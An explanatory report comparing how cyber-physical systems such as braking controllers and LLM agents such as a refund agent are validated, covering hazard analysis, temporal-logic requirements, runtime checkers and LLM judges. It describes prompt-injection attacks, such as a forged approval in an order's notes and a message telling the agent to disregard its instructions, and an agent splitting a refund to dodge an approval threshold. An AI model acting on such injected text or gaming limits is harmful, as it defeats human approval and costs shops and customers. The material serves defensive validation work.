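# Validating cyber-physical systems and validating LLM agents: which methods transfer

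## What are cyber-physical systems and LLM agents, and what does validating them mean?

A cyber-physical system is software that senses and acts on a physical process in a feedback loop. Examples include car brakes, autopilots, insulin pumps and chemical plant controllers. In an early position paper, *Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lee (2006) observed that time in the physical world never stops and many things happen at once, but the programming concepts of the day left out both facts. The glossary entry *cyber physical systems* from NIST, the US standards institute, uses a definition from an international engineering standard, under which the computational and physical parts together determine how the system behaves. Braking software that works in a light car on a dry road may therefore fail in a loaded car on a wet one, even if the code is unchanged.

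An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools and reading the results. A tool call is one request, with its arguments, to outside software, for example to make a payment or delete a file. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists three components: a model, a set of tools, and written instructions. A program runs the model in a loop until the model produces a final answer, an error occurs, or the loop reaches a maximum number of turns. A chatbot that only answers questions is not an agent under this definition, because the model does not control the course of the work.

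The program around the model, often called the harness or scaffolding, is an important part of an agent. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) describes an agent in the language of control engineering. At each step, the agent has a state, made up of the text in the model's working context and any stored memory. The harness chooses which part of the state the model sees, the model picks an action, and the outside world returns an observation. The harness then combines the state, action and observation into the next state. On this account, the model alone has no feedback, and its test score is weak evidence about an agent that contains it. Validating an agent therefore requires validating its model, harness, tools and instructions together.

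### Verification, validation and testing

Verification means checking that a system meets a specification, which is a requirement written precisely enough that someone can judge whether a run of the system satisfied it. Validation means gathering evidence that the system is fit for its intended use in its real surroundings. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) makes much the same distinction. Testing means running the system on chosen inputs and judging what it does, and it can serve either purpose.

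A system can conform to every line of its specification and still be useless or dangerous, because the people who write specifications make mistakes. A specification describes one proposed solution, which may or may not achieve its goals (Pezzè and Young, 2008, *A Framework for Test and Analysis*).

A gap of this kind can survive extensive testing, as it did in a driverless car in the 2007 Urban Challenge, a race organised by the US defence research agency DARPA. Zheng, Julien and colleagues recount in *Perceptions on the State of the Art in Verification and Validation* that a bug went unnoticed through more than 300 miles of test driving and then caused a near collision. The interface to the hardware limited how fast the car could steer, to protect the steering mechanism. When the path planner, a separate piece of software, produced a sharp turn at a higher speed, the car physically could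 not follow it. The failure came from the combination of planner, interface and speed, which apparently never caused a noticeable problem during the test driving.

### A brake and a refund

This report uses two examples throughout. One is an emergency braking system, in which sensors measure the distance to whatever is ahead and a computer decides when to brake. The requirement is that the car stops at least 2 m before a stationary obstacle.

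Elementary physics gives the distance at which braking has to begin. If the car travels at speed v, the brakes take a time τ to respond and then slow the car at a constant rate b, the distance to the obstacle at the moment of the decision must be at least

v·τ + v²/(2b) + 2 metres.

At 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.3 s and a deceleration of 8 m/s², that comes to 6 + 25 + 2 = 33 m. On a wet road that limits deceleration to 5 m/s², it comes to 48 m.

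The other example is a customer-service agent for an online shop. It looks up orders, sends email and pays refunds. It may pay a refund of more than €100 only after a human has approved that specific refund. An approval for €120 on one order does not cover a payment of €180, a payment on a different order, or a second payment of the same €120.

This agent is ordinary. OpenAI uses refund approval as a standard example of work that suits an agent, and its guide advises passing large refunds to a person, according to BABL AI's summary, *OpenAI Releases Practical Guide to Building LLM Agents for Real-World Workflows*. Using a threshold is also common practice. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, part of its guidance for cloud customers, warns that sending every action to a reviewer produces rubber-stamp approvals, and recommends pausing the agent only where human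 judgment would change the outcome.

Both requirements are incomplete. A brake that never lets the car move satisfies the 2 m rule. An agent that splits a €180 refund into two payments of €90 never pays more than €100 at once, so it follows the written rule but defeats its purpose. Both systems would pass verification against the written rules, but validation should reject them.

Engineers have an established process for the brake. They start by identifying hazards, the ways the system could contribute to harm, such as braking too late, too weakly, or hard on a motorway for no reason. From the hazards they derive requirements, first for safety in general and then for particular parts. They also design in backups, such as a second hydraulic circuit or, as roboticlab.eu's *Introduction to Validation and Verification in Autonomy* suggests, mechanical braking for when the electronics fail. They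 build a mathematical model of the car, the road and the controller, then run the controller in simulation and, in stages, on real hardware. Where the model is simple enough, they prove that the controller keeps the car at a safe distance under every condition the model allows. They add a run-time monitor, a separate program that checks the system's behaviour against the specification while the car drives. Finally, they assemble the results into a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a given use. These steps overlap and repeat, since engineers often have to revise the requirements after a failure in simulation.

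### What the two systems share

Feedback is the most obvious common feature. The brake's computer measures the distance many times a second and adjusts, and the agent reads the result of each tool call before it makes the next. In both, an error can lead to more errors, because a wrong action changes what the system observes afterwards.

Both also carry state from one moment to the next. The car's speed determines whether it is safe to wait another tenth of a second. Whether the agent may pay €150 depends on what a human has approved and what the agent has already paid, so a tester cannot tell from one payment alone whether it broke the rule.

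Delay can cause harm in both cases, but in different ways. Suppose the braking system starts to respond when the car is exactly 33 m from the obstacle, but takes 0.5 s instead of 0.3 s. The car now needs 35 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 20 km/h. In the agent's case, suppose the payment service completes a refund but its confirmation arrives late. The agent finds no confirmation and tries again, so the customer receives the money twice.

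Harm tends to arise from a sequence of steps, each of which may look reasonable. Engineers study it through traces, which are time-ordered records of the states, actions and observations in a single run. Corso and colleagues draw two consequences for cyber-physical systems, and both apply unchanged to agents. First, the number of possible failures grows exponentially with the length of the run, because each step multiplies the possibilities. Second, a safety requirement usually concerns both the system and its environment. For example, "do not hit the pedestrian" concerns the car and the pedestrian, and "pay only after approval" concerns the agent and the approver.

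### Where they differ

Physics restricts what a car can do next. At 20 m/s, it will travel about 2 m in the next tenth of a second, give or take a few centimetres, whatever the software commands. Slightly worn tyres lengthen its stopping distance only slightly. Because of this regularity, an engineer can learn a good deal about the car's behaviour at 20 m/s from tests at 18 and 22 m/s. An LLM agent's actions and observations are largely text, which has no such regularity. The notes "refund approved" and "refund not approved" differ by one word but require completely different actions. It is also hard to define a test "between" two customer complaints.

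Some of the differences make an agent's mistakes easier to prevent or undo. Lee's remark about time applies fully to the brake, which cannot wait for approval, whereas a refund can nearly always wait an hour for an approver. Software actions are also sometimes reversible. A shop may be able to stop a payment before it settles, although it cannot recall an email that a customer has read. In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked developers how far they have got with undoing the unwanted actions of deployed agents.

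The environments differ as well. Corso and colleagues represent everything in the environment that could upset a system as a series of disturbances from a known set, with known or estimated probabilities. For the brake, these would include road friction, slope, sensor noise and the position of the obstacle. Engineers can measure all of them, state their limits, and declare an operating domain. This is the set of conditions under which the system is meant to work and for which the evidence holds.

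An agent's environment can include people who try to manipulate it for money. One method is prompt injection, which plants text in data the agent reads to make it follow someone else's instructions. For example, a fraudster might write in an order's delivery-notes field that a manager has already approved a €900 refund to a new account. When the agent looks up the order, the model receives the note in the same text stream as the shop's own instructions and may act on it. According to *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on validating agents, Greshake and colleagues established this problem in 2023, and much later work on agent security builds on it. NIST counts it among the risks that come from having a machine-learning model inside the system, as distinct from the flaws that agents share with other software. In a more direct variant, the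 attacker addresses the agent. OpenAI's guide gives the example of a customer message that tells the agent to disregard its instructions and send $1,000.

Prompt injection is hard to fit into the disturbance model because an attacker looks for weak points and tries a new wording when the old one stops working. Rain, by contrast, occurs with a frequency that doesn't depend on the brake's weak points. Corso and colleagues do describe an "adversary" that picks disturbances, but it is a search procedure that the testers control, and it picks from a set they have defined. Nobody has a comparable list of all the sentences that might mislead a language model, or a probability for each.

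Cyber-physical systems and LLM agents also differ in how much they change between testing and use. Corso and colleagues assume a fixed system in a fixed environment, so they can write s = f(x), where the disturbances x determine the trace s. Under that assumption, a failure found in testing will recur under the same disturbances. The assumption often doesn't hold for an agent, because models usually generate text with some randomness, the supplier may replace the model, and the agent's memory grows with use. OpenAI recommends building a prototype with the most capable model and then trying smaller, cheaper ones in its place, which is like replacing a car's brake controller while keeping the car. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that an agent may itself change its tools, strategy and even objectives while it runs. Control theory has well-established methods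 for controllers that adjust their parameters or switch between modes, but agents may make all of these changes at once, within one feedback loop.

Cyber-physical systems can also change after release. *Validation of Autonomous Systems* (2019) called for continuous validation because manufacturers update cars over the air. Koopman and Wagner noted in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* that tests of self-driving software are not repeatable, and that some of its requirements exist only implicitly, in the training data. *LLM-Guided Synthesis, Testing, and Verification of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zheng, Baruah and Thompson, 2026), the report of a March 2026 research meeting in Japan, states that traditional verification and validation are often insufficient for physical systems with learned components. A car that recognises pedestrians with a neural network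 is somewhere between the simple brake and the refund agent, so a method that fails on agents may have already begun to fail on cars.

### Robots steered by language models

Some systems are both cyber-physical systems and LLM agents, because engineers have connected language models to robots, vehicles and industrial controllers. Du and Chan (2026) survey these systems in *Large Language Models in the Loop* and find a two-layer design the most defensible. A fast conventional controller keeps the machine stable on a scale of milliseconds. The language model supervises more slowly, adjusting a target, a limit or a mode every few seconds or minutes, and a safety filter checks each adjustment before it takes effect. In a car, the model might choose a more cautious speed after reading a weather report, but it would not control the emergency brake.

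This layout lets engineers treat the language model's faults as familiar problems. The model's response time is a delay. A failed call is a lost message, and the controller keeps using the previous setting. A hallucination, a plausible but wrong output, is a disturbance that adds an error δ to the ideal setting. Du and Chan assume that large errors are rare, with a known limit on the probability that δ exceeds any given size ε. If the controller also responds smoothly enough to its settings, a small error in the setting causes only a small error in the motor command, and a machine that tolerates such errors stays near its intended course.

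Du and Chan say this is a template for design, not a theorem. They call the lack of formal stability proofs the field's central open problem and observe that more capable models often have weaker formal assurances. The template also requires a way to measure the size of an error. This is easy for a speed limit, since 52 km/h is closer to 50 than 90 is. It is unclear how to do this for the refund agent. Paying the right amount to the wrong person is not a small error, even if the two account numbers differ by one digit. Methods that depend on measuring how close a result is to the correct one will transfer more easily to robots than to agents that handle text and money.

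### What research on validating agents has covered

In a study first published in July 2026, Mirto and colleagues mapped the research on this problem. They searched five bibliographic databases for work published between January 2019 and March 2026, and had 4,767 records after removing duplicates and papers outside those dates. One reviewer read the titles and abstracts and kept 506. Citation searches and informal routes added 49 candidates, and full-text reading reduced the total of 555 to 262. Each paper had to be about validating, testing, monitoring or assuring software with at least one agent-like feature, such as planning over several steps, using tools with feedback, or working in a closed loop with an outside environment. Some of the 262 papers are therefore about drones and autonomous vehicles and don't involve language models.

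The study opens with five mismatches between what classical component testing assumes and how agents behave. The last column of the table below applies each mismatch to the refund agent.

| Mismatch | Assumption in component testing | What happens with agents | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determinacy | The same test gives the same or an equivalent result | Chance, planning and tool availability produce different traces from the same start | One complaint leads to a refund on Monday and an apology on Tuesday |
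| Decomposition | Evidence about parts, plus a limited set of integration tests, supports claims about the whole | Failures often arise between planner, memory, tools and people | Every tool passes its own tests, and the agent still pays before the approval arrives |
| Specification | Requirements are explicit properties of inputs and outputs | Goals such as "escalate appropriately" are partial and depend on context | The €100 rule is precise; "treat customers fairly" is not |
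| Environment | Stable test fixtures can stand in for operating conditions | Outside services, data and people keep changing | The payment service times out, or a customer lies |
| Temporal | Correctness is a property to establish before release | Memory, updates and new workflows shift behaviour afterwards | A stored note about one generous exception influences later cases |

Mirto and colleagues argue that the environment mismatch is largely shared with cyber-physical practice, where engineers have long dealt with feedback, timing and out-of-date information. They identify three properties as specific to agents, or markedly worse in them. First, agents have open-ended actions, so nobody can list the acceptable traces in advance. Second, their interfaces to tools rely on ordinary-language descriptions, which act as informal contracts and can change without notice. Third, their memory is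 mutable, so their behaviour depends on history and small adaptations accumulate within a single deployment. They link the determinacy and specification mismatches mainly to open-ended actions and informal interfaces, and the temporal mismatch to memory.

The paper assigns the decomposition mismatch to neither side. The Urban Challenge car suggests that it is an old problem, like the environment mismatch. The car's planner and steering interface failed only in combination, which is a textbook case of the decomposition mismatch, and the car used no language model. If so, engineers already have experience with two of the five mismatches, and reuse is most doubtful for the other three. This division is an argument from how the systems work, and the paper presents its list of mismatches as its own synthesis, separate from what it counted.

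Mirto and colleagues assigned each of the 262 papers one main dimension. Of these, 105 mainly address behaviour, roughly whether the agent acts competently and consistently. Another 61 address safety, 47 address interaction among several agents, and 35 address regulation and auditing. Only 14 mainly address the temporal question of whether evidence remains valid after the system or its surroundings change. Of the 105 behavioural papers, 97 contribute a benchmark and none contributes a safety case.

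The imbalance looks recent. Of the 53 papers published before 2025, 14 were behavioural, testing what agents can do, and 7 were temporal, examining how long the results stay true. Of the 209 published since, 91 were behavioural and 7 were temporal. The temporal question would have arisen for few of the systems studied anyway, since only 40 of the 262 were coded as having memory that persisted between sessions.

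The classification seems sound, because a second reader, working independently, chose the same main dimension for 226 of the 262 papers. The selection of papers is less certain, because a single reviewer screened all the records and nobody rechecked a sample of the rejected ones. The study also counts papers without judging their quality, so the 105 papers on behaviour may contain weaker evidence than the 14 on change over time. It is hard to use the study to compare agents with physical systems, because it did not record which papers involve language models. It reports only an impression that the benchmark papers come mostly from research on LLM agents, while the safety cases and closed-loop physical tests come largely from engineers working on autonomous and safety-critical machines.

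## Can the requirements be written so that a machine can check them?

A machine can check a requirement only after engineers have worked out what to require, written it as a specification, and tied every term in it to something that appears in a trace. The test oracle is whatever then determines whether a run passed or failed. For the brake, the oracle can be a one-line condition on a distance. For the refund agent, a formula over tool calls can check some requirements, but nobody has a formula for others that a shop wants, such as "escalate when appropriate".

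### From losses to requirements

Safety engineers in aviation and the car industry often do this with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It grew out of the work of Nancy Leveson, who argued that most accidents in complex, software-heavy systems come from unsafe interactions between parts that each work as designed (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, 2026). The driverless car whose planner commanded turns that its steering could not make fits that description.

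Analysts first name the losses, which are outcomes that stakeholders want to avoid, and then the hazards. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) defines a hazard as a state of the system that leads to a loss when the surroundings are at their worst. For the brake, the loss is an injury and the hazard is a car too close to an obstacle to stop. For the refund agent, one loss is the shop paying money it doesn't owe, and another is a customer never receiving money they are due. The hazards include a payment above €100 that goes out unapproved and a paid claim that still looks open.

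Inverting a hazard gives a constraint, for example that no payment above €100 may go out without an approval for it. A program can't always check the result. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* applies the method to advanced AI and derives the constraint that safeguards must always match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities. This is sensible, but no program can check it until someone decides how to measure both the safeguards and the capabilities.

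The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls what and what feedback each controller receives. In the shop, managers set the policy, an approver grants or refuses large refunds, the agent calls the payment service, and the payment service moves the money. Approval records, order data and payment confirmations flow back as feedback. Each controller acts on the information it has about the situation, and for the agent that is whatever text is in its context. The diagram therefore shows a weakness before anyone runs a test, because the agent's order data arrives through the same channel as text that strangers wrote in the delivery-notes field.

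Analysts then check each control action for four ways it could be unsafe. The table shows this check for one action of each example system.

| How the action can be unsafe | Brake: apply braking force | Refund agent: pay a refund |
|---|---|---|
| The controller doesn't provide it | The car doesn't brake for a stationary obstacle | A customer with a valid claim never gets the money |
| The controller provides it | The car brakes hard on an empty motorway | The agent pays €180 on an approval for €120 |
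| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | Braking starts 0.2 s late | The agent pays before the approval arrives, or pays again because a confirmation is late |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The brakes release before the car has stopped | Not applicable to a single payment; with instalments, the agent keeps paying after it has reached the total |

Finally, analysts write causal scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could happen. The agent might pay without approval because a fraudster planted a false approval in the delivery notes, or because the harness shortened a long conversation and dropped an order number, so that an approval for one order seemed to cover another. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that a loss can occur even when every component in the loop operates properly. In the double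 refund in the previous section, for example, the payment service was slow but worked, and trying again is a reasonable response to a lost message.

These steps don't depend on physics. STPA needs controllers, actions and feedback, and an agent has all of them. Analysts must also be able to list the control actions, which is easy for an agent with three tools and hard for one that can run any terminal command.

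The work is also tedious, since every action needs checking in four ways, and researchers have started to give it to language models. Tetteh and colleagues built a tool in which ordinary code creates an empty slot for each combination of controller, action and type of unsafety, and the model must fill each slot or justify leaving it empty. The tool produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions for each system they tried. The code guarantees that every listed action gets its slots, but the model also wrote the list of controllers and actions, so any action it left out is never checked.

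They then ran the tool on its own design. A pair of Claude models produced text matching all eight safety rules (for example, logging every model call) that the authors had derived for tools of this kind, while a weaker pair matched three. This is modest evidence that a model can find hazards unaided, because the instructions for the run already contained the rules and a program counted matches by looking for set phrases.

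### Two requirements for a calendar agent

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, carried the derivation through to specifications. Their example agent resolves scheduling conflicts using three tools, which list calendar events, change them and send email. In their opening scenario, a user books a treatment appointment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and, without any attacker involved, reveals the reason in its email to colleagues.

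In their version of STPA, they first list everyone the agent affects and what each of them values. They then define losses as violations of those values. For example, the user values privacy, so a leak of private information is a loss. Next, they ask which behaviour could cause each loss and which losses matter enough to address. For the calendar agent, they arrive at two requirements. Notification emails must contain only essential details of the event, and may include private reasons only with the user's authorisation. After every change, the agent must promptly notify all other attendees.

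Both requirements changed when they were made precise. "Promptly" became a rule that emails to the attendees must directly follow each update. A program can check that, but the rule is stricter than the original, because an agent that rereads the calendar before writing the emails now breaks it. "Essential" was replaced by a rule that an email must not send its recipient data labelled private, and information derived from private data inherits the label. The paper proposes that tools supply the labels through an extension of the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. If a tool labels a private appointment as public, an email that reveals it will pass the check.

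Doshi and colleagues tested the rules in a model of the system, with no real agent. They described the tools, messages and labels in Alloy, a logic-based modelling language whose analyser examines every possible trace up to a fixed length. Without the rules, the analyser quickly found traces in which private data reached an outside email. With the rules, it found none, and useful traces remained possible, such as rescheduling an event and telling the participants. This is good evidence that the two rules do not contradict each other or prevent the agent from doing useful work. Doshi and colleagues left to future work the component that would intercept a live agent's tool calls. It is also unknown whether a second team would have derived the same two requirements.

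### A formula for the brake

For quantities that change continuously, engineers have signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements on how measurements change over time. Its smallest statements compare a measurement with a number, such as "gap ≥ 2". Larger ones use "and", "or" and "not", along with temporal operators such as "always" and "eventually", each of which can carry a time window. The brake's requirement becomes

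always (gap ≥ 2),

where the gap is the distance to the obstacle in metres and "always" covers the whole run.

The formula yields more than a pass or a fail. At every moment, subtract 2 from the gap, and then take the smallest result over the run. This is the robustness value, a number that says by how much the trace satisfies or violates the formula:

robustness = minimum over time of (gap − 2).

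If the smallest gap in a run is 3.5 m, the robustness value is +1.5. If it is 1 m, the value is −1. A positive value means the trace satisfies the formula, and a negative value means the trace violates it.

The same idea extends to any formula in the language. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the minimum over its time window and "eventually" takes the maximum. Consider a requirement that whenever the obstacle is closer than 33 m, the deceleration must reach 7 m/s² within half a second:

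always (if distance < 33, then eventually within 0.5 s (deceleration ≥ 7)).

In this logic, "if A, then B" means "not A, or B". Suppose the car is 25 m away and its deceleration over the next half-second peaks at 6.4 m/s². "Not A" has the value 25 − 33 = −8, and B has the value 6.4 − 7 = −0.6. The requirement takes the larger value, −0.6, so the car violates it by 0.6 m/s² at that moment. Because the first value is in metres and the second is in metres per second squared, engineers usually scale each measurement before comparing them.

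This formula also wrongly counts every successful stop as a violation. After a successful stop, the car is 2 m from the obstacle, which is closer than 33 m, and it is no longer slowing down, so the robustness value is −7. Adding "and the car is moving" to the condition fixes this. Mistakes like this are common in formal requirements, and running the formula on a few traces with known verdicts is an easy way to find them.

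The number shows how close a passing run came to failing. A run with a value of +0.1 came much closer than one with +1.5, and automated search for failures relies on that difference. The number also shows how much measurement error the verdict can tolerate. With a value of +1.5, an error of up to 1.5 m in the measured gap cannot turn the pass into a fail. The number doesn't measure harm, because a car that touches the obstacle at walking pace and one that hits it at 50 km/h both reach a gap of zero and score −2. A car whose brake never releases, parked 50 m from the obstacle, scores +48, so engineers need a second formula against unnecessary braking.

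### A formula for the refund agent

The refund rule concerns events, and the important question at each payment is what has happened before it. A past-time formula expresses this. Write pay(o, a) for a tool call that pays amount a on order o, and approve(o, a) for a human's approval of exactly that refund. The rule is

always (if pay(o, a) and a > 100, then previously (no pay(o, a) since approve(o, a))).

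In words, whenever the agent pays more than €100, the trace must already contain an approval for the same order and amount, and the agent must not have paid that amount on that order between the approval and the current payment. Each approval therefore covers only one payment. The table applies the formula to five short traces.

| Trace | Verdict |
|---|---|
| approve(order 17, €120), pay(order 17, €120) | True |
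| approve(order 17, €120), pay(order 17, €180) | False |
| approve(order 17, €120), pay(order 18, €120) | False |
| approve(order 17, €120), pay(order 17, €120), pay(order 17, €120) | False |
| pay(order 17, €90), pay(order 17, €90) | True |

These verdicts don't naturally measure how close a run came to a violation. Order 18 is no closer to being order 17 than any other order is. The amount does offer a partial scale, since an unapproved payment of €101 exceeds the limit by €1 and one of €900 exceeds it by €800, but nothing lies between an approved payment and an unapproved one. A tester could count how many calls would have to change to make a failing trace comply, but that doesn't help much, because the count is one for all three failing traces. The worst of a hundred passing runs of the brake shows how close the system came to failure, whereas a hundred passing runs of the agent all give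 the same verdict, "true", whether the agent never came close to paying early or nearly did so every time.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, a system that checks formulas of this kind. The formulas consist of true-or-false tests, such as whether the agent called a given tool, whether an argument matches a pattern, or whether a count has passed a limit. In one example, the rule requires an approval first and caps refunds at $42. A human has approved a refund, and the agent proposes to pay $50. The test "amount ≤ 42" is false, which makes the formula false, and ContrAgent can detect this before the refund is paid.

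A checker can decide whether the agent has followed the refund rule as soon as it proposes the payment, because everything the rule depends on has already happened. But if the shop requires a confirmation email after every refund, a checker can't report a violation while the session is still running, because the agent may still send the email. Xiao and colleagues treat such a requirement as pending and count it as a failure only if the session ends before the agent meets it.

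The last trace in the table is the split refund from the previous section. A counter can prevent it. If the formula compares €100 with the agent's total payments on the order, including the proposed one, the second €90 needs an approval. An agent could still spread the money over two orders from the same customer, and the shop would then need a total for each customer. The formula can also be false at a legitimate payment. If a manager approves two payments of €120 on one order before the agent makes either, this happens at the second payment. Giving each approval a serial number solves that.

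The formula also depends on where its events come from. Only an entry that the approval system itself wrote to the log should count as an approval. If the checking program accepted any text that mentions an approval, the fraudster's delivery note would satisfy the rule.

### Can language models write the formulas?

Few people in a shop can write temporal logic, so it would help if a language model could translate the policy into it. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) call this translation the bottleneck of the whole field. Their main evidence is one benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a planning language were correct in meaning. They warn that a checker given a wrong formula can report "no violation found" for an unsafe plan.

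Those figures come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024). They asked language models (GPT-4o, o1-mini and three sizes of Google's Gemma 2) to translate descriptions of simple puzzles, such as stacking blocks or carrying balls between rooms, into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), so that a planning program could solve them. Of GPT-4o's translations, 96.1% were valid PDDL and 94.4% were solvable, but only 24.8% described the puzzle in the text. The 34.2% is for the largest Gemma 2 model after extra training on the task. Zuo and colleagues checked each translation by converting it and its reference answer into graphs and testing whether the two described the same problem.

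The score was low partly because of formatting. The models often attached types to objects in puzzles that have none, and accuracy rose considerably when these errors were ignored. The models are also all at least two years old, and newer ones do far better. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, gave 60 Planetarium problems to several models, with up to two rounds of repair and no worked examples. GPT-4.1-mini got 27% right, close to GPT-4o's old score, which suggests that the 60 problems are about as hard as the original set. GPT-5.5 got 93% right and Claude Opus 4.7 got all of them. Repair contributed little, since these two models had already scored 93% and 97% on their first attempts. On this benchmark, the bottleneck that Dantas and colleagues describe has largely gone.

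Tests that use linear temporal logic, the family the refund formula belongs to, come closer to safety rules than puzzle descriptions do. In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) ran two of the strongest current models once on each of three sets of English sentences, and used a program to check whether each formula was equivalent to the intended one. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had six models translate 15 requirements from real software documents five times each, and judged all 450 formulas by hand.

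| Task | Model | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 678 instructions to a robot (Schön and colleagues) | Claude Opus 5.5 / GPT-6 Astra | 91.0% / 88.5% |
| 1,992 sentences that need nested formulas (Schön and colleagues) | Claude Opus 5.5 / GPT-6 Astra | 74.0% / 73.3% |
| 599 commands to a mine rover (Schön and colleagues) | Claude Opus 5.5 / GPT-6 Astra | 97.2% / 96.2% |
| 15 real requirements, first attempt (Newcomb and Ochoa) | GPT 5.2 (best) / GPT 5-mini (worst) | 83% / 63% |

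Nested formulas, in which one temporal condition sits inside another, remain the weak point, and the refund rule is nested. The errors Newcomb and Ochoa found would also matter in a shop. One of their requirements permits a manual override except under two named conditions. Averaged over the six models, only 17% of attempts were correct. A typical wrong formula from GPT 5-mini amounted to "if neither condition holds, the override is permitted". This formula imposes no restriction when one of the conditions holds, so a trace in which someone uses the override anyway satisfies it.

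A translator can make the same mistake with the refund rule. "The agent may pay more than €100 once a human has approved" can turn into "if a human has approved, the agent may pay". That formula is true of a trace in which the agent pays €900 without approval. The correct formula is the converse, "if the agent pays, a human has approved". Another of the 15 requirements lets the person who started a call talk while everyone else only listens. The models often formalised only one half of it, and 27% of attempts were correct.

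The names in a formula are a separate source of error. A rule about "refund" is useless if the tool is called "issue_credit". *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) tested GPT-4o on writing formulas that had to use names from a given context. The model scored 8.3% without examples and 14.7% with five, and most of its failures came from names that did not match the context or did not exist. GPT-4o is an old model, so its scores may be a poor guide to current ones, but restricting the choice of names avoids much of the problem anyway. In ContrAgent, a language model writes a formula with blanks, and ordinary code fills them from a fixed list of tests. The system also translates the finished formula back into English for a person to review.

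Schön and colleagues went further and turned translation into multiple-choice questions, which a small model can answer on a cheap single-board computer. Every resulting formula is well formed. However, the translator cannot correctly translate a rule that its catalogue of patterns cannot express, so its accuracy cannot exceed the share of intended rules that the catalogue covers. For the robot instructions, the catalogue covered 674 of 678 rules, but the translator got only 80% right, so most of its errors came from picking the wrong answer.

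Even at the best reported accuracy, the translations still need human review. If a policy has 37 rules and a model has a 97% chance of translating each one correctly, independently of the others, the probability that all 37 are right is 0.97³⁷, or about one in three. Newcomb and Ochoa recommend special care with every "if … then" and suggest showing the formula to non-experts as a timeline. Checking each formula against a few traces, like the five in the table above, would expose the reversed refund rule, because that formula is true of a payment that nobody approved.

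### When no formula will do

The shop itself has not decided what "Escalate when appropriate" covers, so a better translator would not help. The shop can define some clear cases, such as escalating after three failed attempts to solve a problem, and write those as formulas. The other cases require judgement about the content of a conversation.

A partly formal rule can cover some of that remainder. *RVLLM* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses rules that have a logical structure but whose individual conditions are written in plain language, and a language model decides whether each condition holds. One example, from Singapore's Rapid Transit Systems Act, is "if x is on railway premises, then x is not chewing gum". Given a story about Alex, who chews gum on a train, the model marks "on railway premises" and "chewing gum" as true of him, and it follows logically that he broke the rule. For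 a stranger in the same carriage, the story leaves the second condition unknown. Adding these checks to various models raised the share of violations they detected by 15.7% to 50.2%, depending on the model. The shop could write "if the customer threatens legal action, the agent's next action is to hand over to a person". A language model would have to recognise the threat, and a program could check whether the handover came next.

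If even the conditions resist definition, developers often use an LLM judge, a language model that reads the trace and decides whether the agent did well. This works for any requirement that someone can put into words, but its verdicts need validating too. Agreement figures from 2025 and 2026 vary widely:

- Dantas and colleagues report from a 2025 study of plans for robot-like tasks that LLM judges found up to 90% of the errors and that up to 100% of their objections were correct. They rate the study as being at high risk of bias.
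- Rosa and colleagues compared a GPT-4.1-mini judge with their own reading of 24 translated planning problems. The two agreed on 13. The judge accepted 3 of the 7 unfaithful translations and rejected 8 of the 17 faithful ones.
- Tetteh and colleagues measured agreement between an LLM judge and their phrase-matching program at a kappa of 0.39. Kappa is 0 for agreement at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement.
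- On R-Judge, a set of 571 recorded agent sessions that people had labelled safe or unsafe, Xiao and colleagues give GPT-4o an F1 score of 74.4%, against about 89% for humans. F1 combines the share of unsafe sessions found with the share of alarms that were right.

Some of these results are weaker than they look. Given the accept and reject rates in Rosa and colleagues' sample, guessing would have produced agreement on 12 of the 24 cases, so the judge's 13 corresponds to a kappa of about 0.08. In R-Judge, 301 of the 571 sessions are unsafe, so a program that called every session unsafe would score an F1 of 69%. GPT-4o scored about five points higher. Tetteh and colleagues' low kappa measures agreement with a program that only matches phrases, so it does not show which side was wrong.

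The named judges are also old and mostly small, and a stronger model may do much better, but one result suggests that strength alone does not remove the problem. In Rosa and colleagues' runs with GPT-5.5 and no examples, the judge accepted all 59 Planetarium problems that finished, including 4 that differed in meaning from the reference. A second opinion should catch such errors. A team that uses a judge can at least measure how often it is wrong by having staff label a sample of traces and comparing their labels with the judge's verdicts, separately for traces the judge passed and traces it failed.

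ContrAgent's formulas scored 91.8% on R-Judge, well above GPT-4o, although Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that another system, a Gemini judge with a memory of past cases, did better. In the unsafe sessions that the formulas missed, the sequence of calls had nothing wrong with it, and the danger lay in the meaning of what the agent did. A formula and a judge therefore fail on different traces, which is a reason to use both.

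### Checking how answers change

Metamorphic testing doesn't require the tester to know the right answer. The tester runs the system on one input, changes the input in a way whose effect on the output is known, and checks that the output changes, or stays the same, as expected. For the brake, moving the obstacle 5 m further away should never make braking start earlier in the run.

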